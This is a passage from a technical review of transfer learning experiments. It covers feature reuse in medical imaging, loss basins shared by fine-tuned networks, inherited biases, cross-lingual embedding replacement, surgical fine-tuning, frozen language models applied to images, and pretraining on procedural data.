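| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, scale alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from transfer. A transfer gain is therefore weak evidence that a network has reused anything it learned about images.

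Raghu and colleagues did find some feature reuse, but only in the lowest two layers or groups of layers. When they copied pretrained layers from the bottom up, the first layer gave the largest increase in training speed. Hand-designed edge filters in that layer worked just as well, so this benefit did not require ImageNet. They also found that the lowest layer of ResNet-50 changed little during training even when it started from random weights. A layer may therefore stay close to its pretrained weights just because training changes it little, whatever weights it starts from.

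In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) argued that these results describe a special case, because the target datasets were large and very different from ImageNet. They compared the same three kinds of starting weights on five medical datasets, using two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The skin-lesion scores are recall and the others are AUC, so only scores for the same dataset are comparable.

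| Target data | Network | Usual random weights | Random weights at pretrained scale | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| 25,000 skin lesions | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| 224,000 chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| 224,000 chest X-rays | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| 328,000 tissue samples | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
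| 328,000 tissue samples | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

Scale accounts for nearly all of ResNet-50's gain on tissue samples but none of its much larger gain on skin lesions, the dataset closest to ImageNet. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute the small gains of convolutional networks on both large datasets mostly to scale, but the chest X-ray results do not support this, since scale alone gave no improvement there.

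DeiT-S gained substantially from the pretrained features on every dataset. A transformer has more to inherit than a convolutional network because it has to learn from data that nearby pixels belong together, whereas a convolutional network has this built in through the small filters it applies across the whole image. The transformers benefited mainly from pretrained early layers, while in convolutional networks trained on the smaller datasets, every layer contributed a little. Raghu and colleagues' finding that reuse stops after the lowest two layers therefore does not hold for transfer in general.

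### Shuffling the target images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on four target datasets with 50,000 training images each. One contained chest X-rays. The other three showed the same 345 kinds of object, one in photographs, one in clip art and one in quick hand-drawn sketches. Pretraining improved accuracy on all four datasets, and most on the photographs. On clip art, the pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the network trained from scratch.

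They then cut each image into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave parts of objects recognisable, while one-pixel blocks destroy every shape and preserve only the pixel colours. In the most extreme version, they also moved values between the red, green and blue channels.

Both networks became less accurate as the blocks shrank. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining shrank too, as one would expect if that advantage came from recognising shapes. On sketches it did not shrink. The pretrained network kept learning at a fairly steady speed however small the blocks were, while the network trained from scratch slowed drastically.

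Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pretrained weights carry low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values. But the scale of the weights could produce the same result, and shuffling images cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Weight scale is the more likely explanation for sketches, which are mostly dark lines on a white background and so have a very different distribution of pixel values from photographs. The scale of the starting weights may also have mattered more than usual because the study's ResNet-50 lacked batch normalisation, a step that evens out the size of the signals between layers.

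Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from copies of the network saved at different points in pretraining. Later copies trained faster, but this improvement began to level off at epoch 10 (ten passes through the source data). Accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with copies up to about epoch 60, whereas accuracy on sketches had levelled off by epoch 10. This suggests that early in pretraining a network acquires whatever speeds up fine-tuning, and that it continues to learn useful features long afterwards.

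### Networks fine-tuned from the same weights

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is already there, two networks that start from the same pretrained weights should end up alike. Neyshabur and colleagues compared such pairs with pairs trained from random weights. They measured feature similarity with centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two layers match in which pairs of images they treat as similar or different. They measured weight distance as the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. ResNet-50 has four main groups of layers, and the table gives similarities for the lowest and the highest.

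| Measure | Target data | Two networks from the same pretrained weights | Two networks from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity, lowest group | chest X-rays | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Feature similarity, highest group | chest X-rays | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Feature similarity, lowest group | clip art | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Feature similarity, highest group | clip art | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Weight distance | chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
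| Weight distance | clip art | 178 | 822 |

The difference is in the same direction in every row, but its size varies a lot. The similarity of 0.82 is the highest in either dataset, and the difference in weight distance is modest on chest X-rays. Raghu and colleagues used another similarity measure on retina images and found a much smaller difference in the lowest group of layers, 0.56 against 0.37, and almost none in the highest. Fine-tuned networks stay alike, especially in their lower layers, but the hundredfold differences depend on the measure.

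The evidence from shared mistakes is weaker. On chest X-rays, where accuracy was similar, the number of images that only one network in a pair classified correctly was 16% to 32% lower for pretrained pairs than for pairs trained from scratch, depending on the disease. On clip art, two pretrained networks shared about 84% of their mistakes, compared with about 87% for two networks trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch made many more mistakes, so more of their mistakes would overlap by chance. After a rough correction for this, two pretrained networks are about as similar to each other as two trained from scratch.

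A clearer difference appears when the weights of two networks are mixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained networks, then

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

gives a series of networks that leads from the first to the second as λ goes from 0 to 1. Networks are so nonlinear that the average of two good ones is usually bad, and the rise in loss along the way is called a loss barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from identical random weights. They found none between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some of the mixtures were slightly better than either original. There was no barrier even between a network fine-tuned on clip art and one fine-tuned on photographs. Networks without a barrier between them are said to lie in the same basin of the loss.

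The shared starting weights must therefore already have had some training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which two training runs that split after a short shared phase had no barrier between them. Large language models show the same pattern. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining trained models, calls a shared pretrained start the most important factor in avoiding barriers. *Task Vector Descent* points out that a shared pretrained start still does not guarantee that any two fine-tuned models will combine well.

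Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured the width of these basins by adding random noise to all of a model's weights. Benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. The flat region was wider in larger models. Scores were about as stable when the weights moved in the direction of fine-tuning on familiar data as when they moved randomly, but the flat region was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on data from a different distribution. These flat regions appear only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its answers change smoothly even inside the basin.

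Fine-tuned models also inherit the order of their hidden units. Reordering the units of an MLP layer, together with their connections, does not change what the layer computes, so similar units in two models trained from separate random weights should share positions only by chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether models are related, by matching each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checking whether the matched units occupy the same positions. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models had started from Llama 2's weights and then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

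Models fine-tuned from the same source probably keep nearly the same interfaces between layers, so a module from one has a fair chance of working in another. But when Harun and colleagues exchanged upper layers between models with the same source, accuracy fell sharply.

### Which layers have to change

To find out which parts of a fine-tuned network depend on what it learned from the target, one can reset a single module to its starting weights and leave all the others as they are. If performance collapses, the module is critical. Neyshabur and colleagues used this test and a more graded measure called module criticality. Let θ₀ be the module's starting weights and θ_F its final ones. A point on the straight path between them is

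θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_F

The criticality of the module is the smallest value of

α² ‖θ_F − θ₀‖² / σ²

for which the network's average loss stays below a chosen limit when the module has weights θ_α plus random noise of standard deviation σ. A module has low criticality if it works close to its starting weights or tolerates a lot of noise. It has high criticality if it must move far from the start and then have precise weights.

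In their networks, criticality generally increased towards the output, except that resetting the first convolutional layer also seriously hurt performance. Neyshabur and colleagues take the trend as support for the view that lower layers hold general features and upper layers specialised ones.

The test shows that the upper layers needed more precise adjustment for these targets. But it resets an upper layer while its neighbours keep their fine-tuned weights, so some of the damage may come from breaking the co-adaptation between layers.

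### Inherited faults

A network can also inherit a mistaken association. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why clean target data may not remove it, using a linear classifier with weights w. For an input x with label y, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y)x

where σ is now the logistic function. Every update therefore adds a multiple of some target input to w. If the source taught the classifier to respond to a pattern v, and v is orthogonal to every target input, then w·v never changes. Such patterns always exist when there are fewer target examples than input dimensions.

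They tested this in ResNet-18 by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, which cover 118 classes, and leaving the labels unchanged. They then trained the network on target datasets that contained no squares, added the square to test images, and measured how often a correct classification became wrong. When they retrained only the last layer, the square caused more errors than in a network first trained on ImageNet without the squares, across a range of target datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the effect without eliminating it, though other architectures were more resistant. Adding the square to more source photographs made the source network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the networks after transfer.

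Fine-tuning on target images that lack the square does not train the network to stop responding to it. Salman and colleagues therefore also added squares to target images at random across all classes, so that the square did not predict the class. This removed the bias when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only reduced it when they retrained just the last layer. A new last layer can only reweight frozen features, so it cannot fully separate dogs from squares if both activate the same features.

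Biases that arise more naturally, from skewed training data, can also persist. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, and 1,000 old women. The network learned to associate men with old age. This association survived fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women. With frozen features, it survived even when the target data included men and was balanced for both sex and age.

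They also found that a network fine-tuned from an ordinary ImageNet network can inherit its faults. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences and CIFAR-10 does not. When they laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of a fine-tuned ImageNet network shifted heavily towards one class, while those of a network trained from scratch did not.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether language models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, then measured 32 biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits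 on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data.

Even 0.104 indicates weak grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and pretraining data. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are much more alike, so architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

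Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training stages. They gave it 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", which the instruction-tuned version answered with "Monarch" every time. They call a repeated answer a deep bias if it also returns when the same question comes up in everyday scenarios, and a shallow bias if it does not. From the end of pretraining to the end of all later stages, deep biases rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the requests, and shallow biases from 8.0% to 38.9%. After instruction tuning, the deepest biases matched the pretrained model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. Most of the stable preferences were therefore inherited from pretraining, while later training added many that depended on wording.

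Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove. Further fine-tuning on varied answers cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but shallow biases were more common to begin with, so both fell by about two fifths of their initial rate. Only the results with a better prompt support the claim, with relative reductions of 15% for deep biases and 23% for shallow ones. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that no prompting method tested reliably stopped social biases from carrying over, which is unsurprising because prompting leaves every weight unchanged.

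Fine-tuned models stay close to their source, so one correction can sometimes work on several of them. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that weight changes which reduced bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral also reduced it in their instruction-tuned versions, with only a small loss in language modelling. The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning cannot alter biases learned in pretraining, but its result shows only that instruction tuning left the relevant weights similar enough for the same correction to work.

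## Experiments that keep the upper layers and replace the input side

Switching languages is a natural way to test old upper layers with new lower ones, because different languages use different words for much the same meanings. If the upper layers of an English model represent meanings and not just English words, they should still be useful when the input layer is replaced with one for another language.

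### An English model with new embeddings

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested this with BERT in four steps:

1. They trained a BERT model on English Wikipedia, mainly to predict hidden words.
2. They froze the model's body (every layer above the embedding layer) and trained new embeddings from scratch on Wikipedia text in a second language, with the same objective.
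3. They put the English embeddings back, froze them, and fine-tuned the body on labelled English examples of a task.
4. They swapped in the second-language embeddings and tested the model on the same task in that language.

Training used no translated sentences and no labelled examples in the second language. The two vocabularies shared only a few special symbols, such as the one that marks a hidden word. Step 3 changed the body after the new embeddings had adapted to it, so step 4 can work only if fine-tuning leaves the interface between them almost intact.

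In the main test, XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%. In XQuAD, the model marks the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and the F1 score measures how well they match the correct answer. The table gives averages over all the languages in each test, including English. Each row starting with a plus sign adds an extension to the rows above it.

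| Method | XNLI accuracy | XQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New token embeddings only | 67.8% | 61.1 |
| + new position embeddings | 69.1% | 56.8 |
| + noise during fine-tuning | 70.0% | 57.8 |
| + adapters | 69.5% | 66.8 |
| Joint training on both languages | 71.1% | 67.0 |
| Word vectors aligned before training the body | 60.1% | 39.5 |

Position embeddings represent each token's position in the text, so new ones can help with a different word order. The noise is a set of random numbers added to the English embeddings in step 3, which prepares the body for inputs that don't quite match English. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into the frozen body. The jointly trained model in the table is the closest comparison because it also has a separate vocabulary for each language.

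On XNLI, the extensions narrowed the gap to joint training from 3.3 points to 1.1. They were less reliable on XQuAD, where the new position embeddings failed completely for Turkish and Hindi. Most results come from a single training run, so differences of half a point mean little.

An embedding layer does not use the surrounding words, so it cannot determine what a "not" applies to or whether two sentences conflict. The layers above have to do that, and in step 4 they had learned to do it only from English. A model might still pass XNLI by relying on telltale words, which is one reason Artetxe and colleagues created XQuAD. They also tested paraphrase detection on sentence pairs that share most of their words, where the model with new token and position embeddings reached 86.9%, compared with 87.5% for joint training.

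The new embeddings may simply place each foreign word near its English translation, so that the body receives something like word-for-word English. This would still reuse the body's computation, but translation alone doesn't seem to be enough. The method in the last row of the table, which first aligns the two languages' word vectors and then trains an English body on top of them, did much worse. Embeddings trained through the frozen body can learn whatever format its layers need, which may differ from one that best matches words to their translations.

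When Artetxe and colleagues moved models from other languages into English, grammar transferred less well than meaning. A model trained on English chose the correct verb form for its subject 86.5% of the time, while one of the transferred models did so 58.4% of the time, with chance at 50%. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the transferred models scored close to the English one. But the English model scored only 59.1% on that test, where chance was also 50%, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

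Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, found a similar contrast when they trained the whole model after replacing the vocabulary. They retrained five BERT models, originally trained on Swedish, Dutch, Finnish and Arabic, on English text. The models' average scores on English tasks ranged from 75.5 to 77.9, compared with 73.0 for a model trained from scratch on the same text. Accuracy on the word-meaning test rose by 3 to 4 points, but a measure of how well the models represented sentence structure changed by little more than a point in either direction. Similarity to English mattered little, since one of the Arabic models did better than the Dutch one. Some of the gain could come from the scale of the copied weights, as it did in Raghu and colleagues' medical networks.

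### When the old layers and the new inputs do not match

Training only the embeddings worked much less well when the source model was multilingual. In *Embedding Structure Matters*, Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023) replaced the vocabulary of the multilingual model XLM-R with a smaller one for a single language. They then trained the model on text in that language and fine-tuned it to label each word's part of speech. They compared random starting embeddings with FOCUS, which keeps the vectors of tokens found in both vocabularies and builds each new vector as a weighted average of similar tokens' vectors. The table gives average accuracy over eight languages.

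| Starting embeddings | Body frozen | Body trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2% | 72.4% |
| FOCUS | 84.8% | 91.7% |

Random embeddings under a frozen body did far worse than the original XLM-R, which reached 86.4% with its own vocabulary and no extra training on the language. Unfreezing the body but still starting from random embeddings added 13 points, whereas better starting embeddings added 26 points even with the body frozen.

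Downey and colleagues found that XLM-R's embeddings cluster by script, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and by whether a token begins a word. They suggest that the frozen layers are adapted to vectors from these clusters and that randomly initialized embeddings don't move into them during training. This is plausible, but other differences complicate the comparison with an English source model. XLM-R had already been trained on several of the target languages, which makes it a demanding baseline, and Downey and colleagues trained the new embeddings for 100,000 steps, while Artetxe and colleagues used 250,000.

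In *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining*, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested how much the body helps with and without its embeddings. They started from RoBERTa, an English model, and trained it on Wikipedia text in 94 languages. The new vocabulary differed from RoBERTa's, so they could copy embeddings only for words in both. The table compares several starting points after the same amount of multilingual training. The first three tests are question answering, scored by F1, and the others are scored by accuracy.

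| Copied from the English model | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDiQA | XNLI | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3 | 39.9 | 26.8 | 57.9 | 77.8 |
| Body and embeddings | 57.9 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 64.6 | 83.2 |
| Body and embeddings, body frozen | 45.2 | 41.1 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| Body only | 43.5 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| Embeddings only | 46.8 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 55.7 | 77.9 |

The frozen English body did better than training from scratch on three of the five tests, so it could serve as the body of a multilingual model. Updating all the weights did better on every test.

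Copying the body without its embeddings caused negative transfer on four of the five tests, even though training could then update every weight. This is probably because random embeddings send the body meaningless vectors, so the first updates damage its layers before the embeddings have adapted. Also copying a relatively small number of matching embeddings produced a large gain instead. Copied upper layers can therefore help a lot or hurt, depending on whether training starts with inputs they can use.

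Transfer sometimes works without new embeddings. In *On the ability of monolingual models to learn language-agnostic representations*, de Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2021) fine-tuned whole BERT models directly on tasks in languages the models had not been pretrained on, keeping the original vocabulary. On English question answering, a German model scored 78.3, compared with 88.3 for an English model and 21.5 for one with no pretraining. But on Vietnamese sentence pairs, the German model scored 48.0%, below the 54.1% of a model with no pretraining, while an English model scored 64.2%.

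Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, trained a second network to predict the embeddings for each new vocabulary instead of retraining them. The network splits a new token into pieces that the old vocabulary contains, looks up the old vectors for those pieces, and combines them into one vector. During its training, the vocabulary keeps changing while the language model's body stays fixed, so the network has to learn to produce embeddings that work with that body across vocabularies.

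With vocabularies made for individual languages, XLM-R's average XNLI accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 71.2%. With FOCUS, used without further training, it fell to 68.6%. XLM-R had already been trained on the languages in this test, so the result is about adapting to a new input format, not learning a new language. A predictor trained for Mistral-7B also worked for a fine-tuned version of it, which is further evidence that fine-tuning preserves the interfaces between layers.

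### How far up the language matters

Replacing the embeddings treats everything above them as independent of the language. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) examined frozen language models adapted to a new language by training small adapters between their layers. The models' intermediate predictions stayed mostly in the source language, and the target language became prominent only in the last few layers. The adapters also largely preserved the structure of the frozen models' representations. They seem to convert the new language into a form the frozen layers can process, then convert the result back at the end.

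This would justify keeping the middle layers fixed, as the translation recipe in *LLaMAX2* does. It would also justify taking the middle layers from a model trained on mathematics in English and the outer layers from one trained on another language, as in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024).

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) suggests that the middle layers are not completely independent of language. The study measures the loss barrier between adapters trained on mathematics in English and adapters trained on mathematics in a target language. Adapting only the early layers of the English adapter could move it into the same basin as the target-language one. Adapting only the middle layers also removed the barrier for most pairs, while adapting the final layers helped least.

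The paper concludes that an adapter trained in English does not adequately encode the new language or combine the encoded meanings. The lack of a barrier between two solutions shows that they are compatible, which is weaker evidence than higher accuracy in the target language. Still, the result could help explain why updating the whole body worked better than freezing it in Chi and colleagues' experiments.

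### Surgical fine-tuning

Images can also change at the input while their content stays the same, for example when a camera adds noise. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, used the term surgical fine-tuning for training one block of neighbouring layers and freezing all the others. If they train only the first of n layers, the adapted network is

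f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁′(x)))

where f₁′ is the retrained layer and f₂ to fₙ keep their source weights. This differs from learning new embeddings from scratch, because f₁′ starts from the source weights. It already produces roughly the right format, and training only has to correct for the change in the input.

Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of shift between source and target data, and the best block to train depended on the kind:

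- **Input shift:** the images show the same things but have noise, blur or other corruption. Training the first block worked best.
- **Feature shift:** the classes are the same but contain different subtypes, such as other kinds of vegetable in the class "vegetables". Training a middle block worked best.
- **Output shift:** the relationship between features and labels changes. In one test, they renumbered the ten CIFAR-10 classes from y to 9 − y. Training the last layer worked best.

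On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3% on average. Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that each shift changes only one step in the process that produces the data, so the network needs to change only in the corresponding place. Renumbering the classes, for instance, leaves the network's visual features valid.

The experiments also used two datasets with natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose lighting varies between hospitals. FMoW contains satellite images in which the shape and spacing of buildings vary between regions. The network was a vision transformer pretrained on images and text.

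| Layers trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Lee and colleagues treat the difference between hospitals as close to an input shift and the difference between regions as close to a feature shift. These labels fit the results, but one could have argued for other labels if the results had been different. Comparing the best of several blocks with a single full fine-tuning result also favours surgical fine-tuning, especially with only three runs of each. The seven other datasets make the general pattern more convincing than either of these two datasets would on its own.

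Full fine-tuning could in principle find any solution that surgical fine-tuning finds, but with few target examples it also changes layers that were already right. Lee and colleagues prove this effect for an idealised two-layer network. In their experiments, the advantage of training only the first block shrank as they added target images, and it was also smaller when they used a different optimiser, AdamW.

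Freezing the upper layers mattered more when the target images had no labels. Lee and colleagues used a method that averages the network's predictions over altered copies of each test image, then adjusts the weights to make that average more confident. When the adjustments accumulated over a stream of corrupted ImageNet images, updating all the layers reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. The method can make a network more confident in wrong predictions, and freezing the upper layers limits this effect.

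An engineer still has to know which block to train. Lee and colleagues tried two automatic rules based on the size of the gradients in each layer. Training the layers these rules selected could beat full fine-tuning, but did not beat the best manual choice.

### Language models applied to images and proteins

A larger change is to replace text with another kind of data. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2, a language model. They trained a new linear input layer, a new linear output layer, the position embeddings, and the scale and shift values in the normalisation steps. For small photographs, these trained parts made up about 0.09% of the weights. Only the frozen attention layers could combine information from different positions.

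The tasks included recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested list operations (ListOps), classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), and predicting how proteins fold. Lu and colleagues reported that the frozen language model performed comparably to a transformer trained entirely on each task. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model scored 72.1% and the transformer trained from scratch scored 70.3%, but the frozen model had 36 layers and the other had 3. A frozen 12-layer model scored 68.2%.

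They also compared the frozen language layers with other frozen layers of the same depth:

| Frozen layers | Bit memory | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on language | 100% | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Random, at the language model's scale | 100% | 37.4% | 97.2% | 56.5% | 11.0% |
| Usual random weights | 75.8% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| Trained on images | 100% | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 7.5% |

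Layers pretrained on language beat layers with the usual random initialization on every task in the table. On the first three tasks, random weights at the right scale gave most or all of the same benefit, so those gains are weak evidence that the model reused computation learned from language. CIFAR-10 is better evidence, because adjusting the scale of the random weights made the result worse there.

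The main challenge came a few months later from *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021), which pointed out that Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate, 0.001, for nearly all tasks. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and 0.001 is close to the point where training a whole transformer breaks down. Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and chose the best for each method. They also fixed an error that had cut off long sequences in the ListOps data and dropped the closing brackets, making many problems impossible to solve. In the last column, the model receives a CIFAR-10 image as a sequence of single grey pixels.

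| Model | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Language weights, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random weights, all trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Language weights, all trained | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The frozen language model now scored lower than a model trained from scratch on all four tasks, by more than 11 points on two of them. Whether this counts as negative transfer depends on the baseline. Language pretraining helped on every task when compared with the same frozen model without pretraining, but reusing frozen layers was a poor choice if the whole network could be trained instead. When Rothermel and colleagues trained all the layers, starting from language weights made a substantial difference only on the pixel-by-pixel images, where it added almost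 6 points.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, also found that language weights helped image classification when they trained all the layers. GPT-2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 58.0% to 60.4%, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 49.3% to 64.7%. When they trained only the first five layers of GPT-2 and kept the others frozen, its accuracy was 59.7%, almost as high as when they trained them all.

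Luo and Shen credit the early layers with preserving useful structure from language, but only the frozen upper layers kept their language weights. The experiment therefore fits their explanation less well than the idea that new lower layers feed an old computation. It is harder to say how much of the result depends on the language weights, since even random frozen layers did fairly well in Lu and colleagues' tests.

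Another of Luo and Shen's results suggests that part of the benefit is easier training. They gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can only memorise because they are unrelated to what the images contain. Starting from weights pretrained on language, GPT-2 fitted 93.9% of the training labels, compared with 34.2% from random weights.

Starting from language weights does not always help. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that initializing a vision encoder from the language model Qwen3-0.6B did not improve its frozen visual features, possibly because the model already predicted captions well from the preceding words and had less need to learn from the image. It attended mostly to the text prompt rather than the image.

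### Images translated for a frozen language model

Current systems that attach images to a frozen language model use a trained vision encoder instead of feeding in raw pixels as Lu and colleagues did. A small projector translates the encoder's output into vectors of the kind the language model receives for words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected the encoder from Kimi K2.6, a model that already handled images, to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only the projector, which has 50 million parameters.

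On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without the image and 56.8% with it. Guessing would give 12.2%, so the text alone accounted for much of the score. The image added 14.5 points without any change to the language model. With the newer GLM-5.3, the gain was 21 points.

The benefit was uneven. Images raised accuracy by about 24 points on questions about spatial relations but lowered it by 14 on comparing how much light surfaces reflect. On tasks that involve several images, average accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.6%, and nearly half the responses contained no usable answer. The projector had been trained only on single images. When Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples of matching points between images, accuracy on that kind of task rose from 26.2% to 56.4% in a separate test. The language model was still frozen, so the earlier failure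 was not due to a fixed limit on what its layers could do.

They also looked for where the system recognises objects. A linear probe on the projector's output could separate an object from its background almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96, and the 78 layers of the language model improved this by at most 0.03. The vision side therefore seems to supply the concepts, at least for distinctions as basic as telling a dog from the grass around it.

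The frozen layers did contribute to answering exam questions, which takes more than recognising objects. With the same encoder and training method, MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model to 45.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one, while accuracy without the images stayed roughly flat. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was slightly lower, at 43.4%.

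## Experiments that train on abstract patterns first

When a language model helps to classify photographs, the gain could come from knowledge of the world, general ways of processing a sequence, or a convenient scale of weights. Procedural data narrows the possibilities because it consists of meaningless sequences generated by a short algorithm, which share no words, facts or images with the target task. If a network trained on balanced brackets then learns English faster, it must have inherited either some abstract structure, such as a way to find an earlier item in a sequence, or a side effect of training, such as the scale of its weights.

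Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, used this idea to study language learning. They trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 on a formal language with a single structural principle, then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, and measured how well it predicted each one. Later studies use a wider range of rules:

| Task | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | each closing bracket matches the last one still open |
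| Crossing brackets | ( [ { ] ) } | every bracket closes eventually, in any order |
| Copying | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 | repeat the input |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | keep only the first of each symbol |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | add each number to a pile, remove the top one at P, then list the rest from the top |

### Copying attention layers and MLP layers separately

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and vectors of 16 numbers, on one kind of procedural data and then on a target task. In the recall task, the model receives 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must output the value paired with it.

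Full transfer copies the attention layers, the MLP layers and as much of the embeddings as it can. Attention-only and MLP-only transfer copy just the layers they are named for and start everything else from random weights. In all three cases, Shinnick and colleagues then trained the whole network on the target task. The table gives average recall accuracy over ten runs. A network trained from scratch reached 11.3%.

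| Source task | Full transfer | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (four types) | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Copying | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

The cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its neighbours' states.

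When copying was the source task, the transfer gain was +87.7 percentage points for the attention layers alone, −4.3 for the MLP layers alone, and only +7.5 for full transfer. The attention layers probably helped because the two tasks need similar operations. A model has to find the right place in the input and bring the next symbol forward to copy a sequence, and it has to find the earlier marker and bring forward the symbol after it to recall a value.

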